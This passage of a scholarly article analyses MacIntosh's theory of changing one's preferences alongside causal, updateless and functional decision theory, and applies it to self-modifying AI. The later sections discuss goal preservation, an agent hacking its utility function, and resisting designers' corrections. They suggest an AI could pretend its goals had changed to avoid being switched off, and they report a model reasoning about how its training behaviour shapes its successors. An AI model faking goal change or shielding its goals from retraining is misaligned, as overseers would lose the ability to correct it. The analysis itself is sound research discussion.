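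A CDT agent might get that million if it suspects that it is the predictor's simulation, because taking one box in the simulation would cause the predictor to fill the real box. MacIntosh's agent could reason the same way about its preferences. But *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that, in at least one simple problem, CDT cannot reach the policy that is best in advance. This holds for any theory of how agents should estimate where they are, or which copy they are, that meets the paper's conditions.

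### Does the reversion problem refute UDT?

UDT resembles the version of Gauthier's theory that *Preference's Progress* labels (d). On this version, a choice is rational if it expresses the disposition that is best overall. MacIntosh objected that rational agents must respond to changed circumstances, such as when a partner has already cooperated.

A UDT agent's policy can prescribe different acts for different inputs, but the agent ranks policies using the probabilities it had before any input arrived. It therefore chooses the same policy after its partner has cooperated as it did before. Gauthier's agent reverts because it judges a disposition by the effects still to come, which a UDT agent never does.

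Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information unless the victim pays $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. An FDT agent that receives the threat still refuses, and does not want to switch to CDT just this once, because blackmailers target agents who would switch. It refuses even if the blackmailer has made a mistake, provided such mistakes are rare. If they happen 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than paying, but above 0.1 per cent refusing costs more and the agent pays.

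This puts FDT closer to Gauthier's theory of the 1980s than to his 1994 article, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite. An agent that refuses a mistaken blackmailer loses $1,000,000, but it would have lost only $1,000 if it hadn't committed to refusing. Under Gauthier's later test, an agent shouldn't keep a commitment that leaves it worse off than if it had never made it. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* also compares FDT with Gauthier's earlier view in *Morals by Agreement*.

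MacIntosh could still ask why an agent should use probabilities that it knows are out of date. This serious question is different from the reversion problem, because applying UDT a second time changes nothing. To refute UDT, MacIntosh would need to show that rational agents must judge their options by what they now know, which UDT's defenders deny.

The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating these choices as cooperation with one's past self. The recommendations stay the same but may seem less strange. However, this makes MacIntosh's objection harder to avoid, because he can ask why the agent should keep cooperating with its past self once doing so no longer benefits it.

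### Problems that punish a way of choosing

In 2013 MacIntosh considered whether a rational agent could have a fixed list of aims, one for each situation. He argued that for any such list, one could invent a case in which people disposed to follow the list would follow it more successfully if they conditionally intended not to. A UDT policy is also a fixed list, though of acts instead of aims, so it might seem open to the same argument.

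Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, for any decision theory, someone can design a problem that punishes it. A mind reader could, for example, give $1,000,000 only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They claim only that FDT succeeds in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They don't have a precise definition of fairness. If someone punished anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of an FDT agent, FDT agents would always lose, even though the outcome depends only on behaviour.

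If MacIntosh's case rewards people who would do a certain act in some unlikely situation, the best policy already includes that act. If it rewards people for departing from their policy, whatever that policy is, then it rewards a way of choosing and isn't fair. MacIntosh may be right that every policy fails in some case, but it doesn't follow that any single case defeats them all. His own theory is no safer, since a mind reader could pay only people who would never change their preferences for gain.

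MacIntosh's approach does better on some problems that aren't fair by this standard. In one of his 1993 examples, you want as many of someone's marbles as possible, and the owner will give you five if you come to hate marbles. By your present preferences five marbles are better than none, so MacIntosh thinks you should come to hate them, even though you will then be sorry to get five. A UDT or FDT agent could get the marbles by taking a pill that changed its preferences, but its decision rule alone wouldn't change them. The example is odd, but people do care about each other's preferences as well as their actions. MacIntosh mentions a lender who would be happier lending you money if you weren't so fond of it.

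### Objections to FDT

Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, thinks it would be insane to accept ruin when you could pay a blackmailer $1. In his view, you can no longer avoid the blackmail, so it is irrelevant that people who refuse to pay are blackmailed less often. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises, but he also questions whether FDT agents do better. They are blackmailed less often, but they do worse than CDT agents when it happens.

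A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* replies that critics compare the theories in situations that have no chance of happening. Schwarz had already answered a similar comment by saying that his predictors are very reliable but not perfect, so an FDT agent could be blackmailed.

Schwarz's other main example is about having children. Suppose you know that having them would make you miserable, but you think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. An FDT agent therefore has children. MacIntosh's agent doesn't, because nothing it now does or wants can affect whether it was born.

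William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has a starker example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right-hand one is empty but costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right-hand box, and she makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. An FDT agent takes the left-hand box. As a policy, this saves $100 almost every time, and the risk is worth taking unless you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that you already know what is in both boxes, so you should take the empty one.

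MacIntosh's agent pays the $100 if it only learns about the boxes when it reaches them. But if it had known about them before the prediction, it would have come to prefer the left box to save $100. If the predictor then made a mistake, which is very unlikely, the agent would willingly take the bomb. MacIntosh therefore can't use the example against FDT without accepting much the same criticism of his own theory.

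MacAskill and Schwarz both argue that FDT is too vague as well. An FDT agent has to imagine that a mathematical function has a different output from its actual one, and Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. MacAskill adds that a predictor might rely only on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She wouldn't be running anything like your decision procedure, so an FDT agent should apparently take both boxes. It also isn't always clear whether two machines are running the same procedure. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of answers where ours has none, and whether it does the same sums as ours would depend on what the sign means there.

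Yudkowsky and Soares agree that working out what depends on a procedure's output may be the largest open problem for FDT. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims, even though either the claim or its denial is probably contradictory. This is some reason to think the problem can be solved, though it doesn't show how. MacIntosh only needs to know what having a preference would cause, which is hard to predict but doesn't require supposing that a false mathematical claim is true.

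The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that FDT is too vague to recommend anything and that its apparent recommendations are implausible. It also argues that decision theory is about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. A commenter on LessWrong objects that this wins the argument by definition.

Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent that cares about other people. Suppose two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that clone goes free and the other gets ten years. If each clone cares equally about both sentences, confessing always leads to a total of ten years, but staying silent might lead to only two. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer.

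This is close to MacIntosh's solution, except that Schwarz has evolution or a designer supply the preferences. The difference matters for the clones because, once they are in separate cells, a clone that cares only about its own sentence has no reason, by MacIntosh's test, to start caring about the other's. Someone would have had to give the clones that concern beforehand.

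## Would an artificial agent that can rewrite itself change its goals?

MacIntosh wrote mostly about people, who find it hard to change what they want. Such changes might be easy for a program that can rewrite its own code. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh asks whether his argument applies to beings that follow rules but have no preferences, such as "program-following machines". He thinks it does, provided the machine ranks its rules. The ranking gives the machine something like an aim, and without that, it could not act correctly as opposed to merely moving.

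Suppose a machine's top rule is to spend as little time in jail as possible, which is also what the prisoners in the Prisoner's Dilemma want. If it and another machine with the same rule both defect, they serve longer sentences than they need to. The machine would follow its rule more successfully if it gave higher priority to a rule of cooperating with machines that had made the same change. MacIntosh's test therefore works the same way for rules as for preferences. Instead of rules or preferences, AI researchers usually speak of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. MacIntosh rules out a machine with separate rankings of preferences and rules, because when the two conflicted, nothing would settle what it was rational for the machine to do.

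### Changing a goal or installing a device

In 2013 MacIntosh compared changing one's preferences with arming a doomsday device, such as an exoskeleton you can't take off that will force you to press the retaliation button if an enemy attacks. Suppose the only device available is a pill that makes you want to retaliate. The pill would deter attacks just as well, but you would press the button willingly, and pressing it would be rational given your new desires.

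A program that can rewrite itself could either add a routine that retaliates whatever its goals are, or edit the goals themselves. The routine is less secure, because after an attack a program that still hates harm has reason to delete it. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) considers a similar safeguard, a system designed to feel sick at the thought of changing its own code. The system would just have another problem to solve, and might build other agents to run the changed code for it. The reversion problem therefore returns for any commitment that a program can remove and still has reason to remove, but a program that has changed its goals has no such reason.

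MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, applies the commitment argument to autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human approving each strike. Two of his thirteen cases for using them depend on it. In one, a commander threatens to launch a weapon, and not recall it, unless the enemy meets a demand. The threat works only if the enemy expects the commander not to reconsider, so MacIntosh again recommends that the commander come to care more about carrying out the strategy than about its original purpose. Compassion that the commander foresaw feeling is no reason to recall the weapon, but learning that it will kill far more people than expected is.

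In the other case, nobody can recall the weapon, and it carries out a threat that its owners could not rationally or morally carry out themselves. This makes the threat credible, but the owners can no longer correct a mistake. MacIntosh accepts a related limit for weapons too destructive to use lawfully. He holds that threatening to use them is permissible only if accidents, corruption and human error are extremely unlikely to set them off. He suggests that a very sophisticated AI might control them more safely than a person would. That would be true only if the AI kept the goals its makers gave it.

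### Three ways to value a changed future

Whether an agent keeps its goals depends on how it values a future in which it has different ones. MacIntosh illustrates this with two offers from someone who owns many marbles. You have none and want as many as possible. In the first offer, the owner is tired of guarding the marbles and will give you five if you come to want exactly five, since you would then have no reason to steal more. In the second, described earlier, you get five if you come to hate marbles. If you refuse, you get nothing.

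MacIntosh considers three rules for deciding. The first, his own, is to make it as likely as possible that the world will be as you now prefer, whatever you will think of it by then. The second is to satisfy your present and future preferences, each at the time you have it. The third is to satisfy only your present preferences, and only if you will still have them when you get what you wanted. MacIntosh doesn't discuss the offer in the bottom row of the table.

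| Offer | Serve present preferences | Serve the preferences you have at each time | Serve present preferences only while they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five marbles if you come to want exactly five | Accept | Accept | No reason to accept |
| Five marbles if you come to hate marbles | Accept | Depends which disappointment is worse | No reason to accept |
| No marbles, but a pill that makes you want none | Refuse | Accept | No reason to accept |

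You should take the pill only under the rule in the middle column. MacIntosh calls that rule "stoicist", because under it people should want only what they can get. He also argues that nobody can follow it consistently. For example, if you now prefer spending your money on films to saving for a house, but will prefer the house at fifty, following the rule would mean choosing as if you preferred each to the other.

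Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made a similar distinction for AI. In one of their models, an agent chooses at every step both what to do and which utility function to have next. The utility function u scores each step from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later steps count for less. If t is the present step and k runs from t onwards, the agents they define maximize the expected value of these sums:

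- Hedonistic: Σ γ^(k−t) u_(k+1), which scores each step by the utility function the agent will have by then.
- Ignorant: Σ γ^(k−t) u_t, which scores every step by the present utility function but predicts the future as if self-modification would not affect the agent's later choices.
- Realistic: Σ γ^(k−t) u_t, with correct predictions of what the modified agent would do.

Their example is an agent that is rewarded for winning at chess. It finds a bug that lets it set its utility function to 1 in all circumstances by typing a command. A hedonistic agent types the command, because it then scores 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Playing chess well can't earn a higher total. Afterwards the agent might care only about surviving to keep collecting its score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to the command and could damage itself by accident. A realistic agent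 refuses to type it, because its future self would then have no reason to win.

By these definitions, the realistic agent follows MacIntosh's rule, and the hedonistic agent follows the rule that recommends the pill. MacIntosh's proposal therefore doesn't recommend adopting goals that are easy to satisfy. He answered this worry in 1991, when several people, including Peter Danielson, asked why a prisoner shouldn't come to regard life as a triumph whenever he cooperated. MacIntosh replied that utility only measures how much someone prefers one outcome to another and isn't a substance to collect, and that becoming easy to please doesn't get a prisoner the short sentence he wants.

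Everitt and colleagues point out that their result doesn't stop the realistic agent from cheating in another way, by tampering with the chess program to get the reward without winning.

### When should an agent keep its goals?

Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to protect its present goals from change because keeping them makes it more likely to achieve them. Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would have this tendency. Bostrom (2012) calls it goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will*. He thinks it may be even more basic than self-preservation, because software that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy.

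Everitt and colleagues prove a version of the claim. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will choose equally well by the original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. Picking a successor that would choose worse after some possible observation would lower the agent's expected score, so an optimal agent would not do it. The same argument applies to each successor's choice of its own successor.

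An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covers agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. The paper cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's similar conclusion about the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine may rewrite its utility function only if it can prove that the change is useful by the standard of its current one. This is almost exactly MacIntosh's test for changing a preference.

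MacIntosh reaches a different result because he drops Everitt and colleagues' assumption that what an agent observes next doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. They call it mainly technical, and it is reasonable if nobody can look inside the agent. But in the deterrence dilemma, whether the leader observes an attack depends on what the leader wants.

In the earlier example, the leader's change of preferences prevents a net 49 expected harms. It prevents 49.5 by making an attack unlikely, but it also makes the leader's later conduct worse by its old preferences, because a 1 per cent chance that the leader will add 50 harms amounts to 0.5 expected harms. If the enemy couldn't see what the leader wanted, it would attack anyway, and the leader would add 50 harms without preventing any.

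MacIntosh's test therefore supports goal preservation, with exceptions. An agent's preferences affect the world through its actions, and sometimes in other ways, such as through the reactions of people who can tell what it wants. If the agent already does whatever is best by its present preferences, changing them can't improve its actions by that standard. It should keep them unless the change brings some other benefit that outweighs the loss from acting differently.

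Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals, and the test covers them all. In the one closest to MacIntosh's cases, partners won't make a deal with an agent they can't trust, so the agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them check that it has done so. In the second, others simply care what the agent wants, as the owner of the marbles does. In the third, the agent has goals about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. In the fourth, part of the agent's utility function is so unlikely to affect a decision that it may not be worth the storage it takes up.

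Miller and Yampolskiy, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, extend the list to threats, bargaining and blackmail. They consider an artificial general intelligence whose utility function others can at least partly observe. They argue that in a very competitive environment, such systems might end up with nearly the same utility function, the one that best influences other agents. This would conflict with a strong form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. An intelligent system would instead have reasons to move towards particular goals. They add that this doesn't weaken the arguments that AI is dangerous.

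In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. MacIntosh would agree that an agent needn't pursue goals it has given up. But he judges a change by the preferences the agent has when it decides, and the chess agent still wants to win while it is deciding whether to type the command. The timing argument is stronger when a goal fades without a decision. Even then, an agent that foresaw this would have reason to prevent it while it still had the goal.

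### Agents that can read each other

If agents can see what others want, each has to decide what to want in response. In MacIntosh's answer for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent initially prefers exploiting a cooperator above everything else. It then changes its top preference to defecting against anyone who has defected or probably will, anyone who always defects, and anyone who always cooperates. Its second preference is joint cooperation, and its third is the act of cooperating with agents who choose as if they had the same first two preferences.

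The agent exploits unconditional cooperators because they would cooperate whatever it wanted, so by its original preferences it gains nothing from coming to treat them better. Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992), which has computer programs play such games against each other, defends a similar strategy. Its "reciprocal cooperators" cooperate only when this is necessary to get cooperation in return.

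MacIntosh says his solution shows that it can be rational to be moral, since his agents come to value cooperation for its own sake. But an agent that cheats people because they are reliably kind is not moral in any ordinary sense. The ranking is also best only if exploiting others has no further bad consequences for the agent. If other agents refused to deal with anyone who exploited unconditional cooperators, it would be rational by MacIntosh's test to treat those cooperators well.

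Danielson worried that preferences of this kind were circular. If each of two agents prefers to cooperate only if the other prefers to, neither yet has a definite preference. MacIntosh avoids this by having each agent adopt the whole ranking in advance, whether or not the other does. Each agent then checks what the other prefers and acts accordingly.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) examines a similar circularity in programs that read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate.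 If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. Since the system can prove this conditional, it can also prove that both programs cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate. A variant called PrudentBot requires a second proof before it cooperates, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator wouldn't, so PrudentBot defects against it, as MacIntosh's agent would. But PrudentBot doesn't have to change its preferences, and it examines what its opponent will do instead of what its opponent wants.

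Danielson also objected that agents free to revise their preferences might each adopt more extreme ones to demand more in return for giving way. MacIntosh replies that this doesn't happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both agents gain by coordinating, but his reply doesn't cover bargaining. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and each comes to prefer getting nothing to getting less than $9. Either would gain by being the only one to do this, but if both do it, they can't agree and get nothing. Miller and Yampolskiy's competitive environments could produce the same result.

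### When someone else makes the change

Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that an agent makes to itself. They warn that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function, and that if it were built to learn its goals gradually, it would want to turn itself into an agent that had stopped learning.

The answer is more qualified under MacIntosh's test, because the designers can respond to what the agent wants. MacIntosh describes adults responding to children in this way. Children start out selfish, depend on adults for everything and are bad at hiding what they want. Adults withhold approval and trust until they see that a child values fairness for its own sake, so the child's selfish aims give it a reason to acquire better ones. The child keeps these better aims as an adult, unless they in turn give it a reason to change.

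By the same reasoning, an AI could accept new goals if its developers would otherwise switch it off, leaving its present goals unserved. But this works only if the developers can tell whether its goals have changed. If they can see only its behaviour, it would serve its present goals better by keeping them and pretending they had changed.

Developers don't usually offer language models a bargain of this kind. Training adjusts a model's parameters in response to its outputs, and the model can influence the result only through what it does during training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the AI safety lab Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo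 warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

The report is evidence that a model can connect its current behavior with what later models will be like, which it would have to do to protect its goals deliberately. It isn't evidence that a model would change its goals to gain something from others, because the trainer makes the changes and GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting its goals, not trading them. To test MacIntosh's prediction, researchers would have to let a model choose its successor's goals and have another agent read those goals before deciding how to treat the successor.
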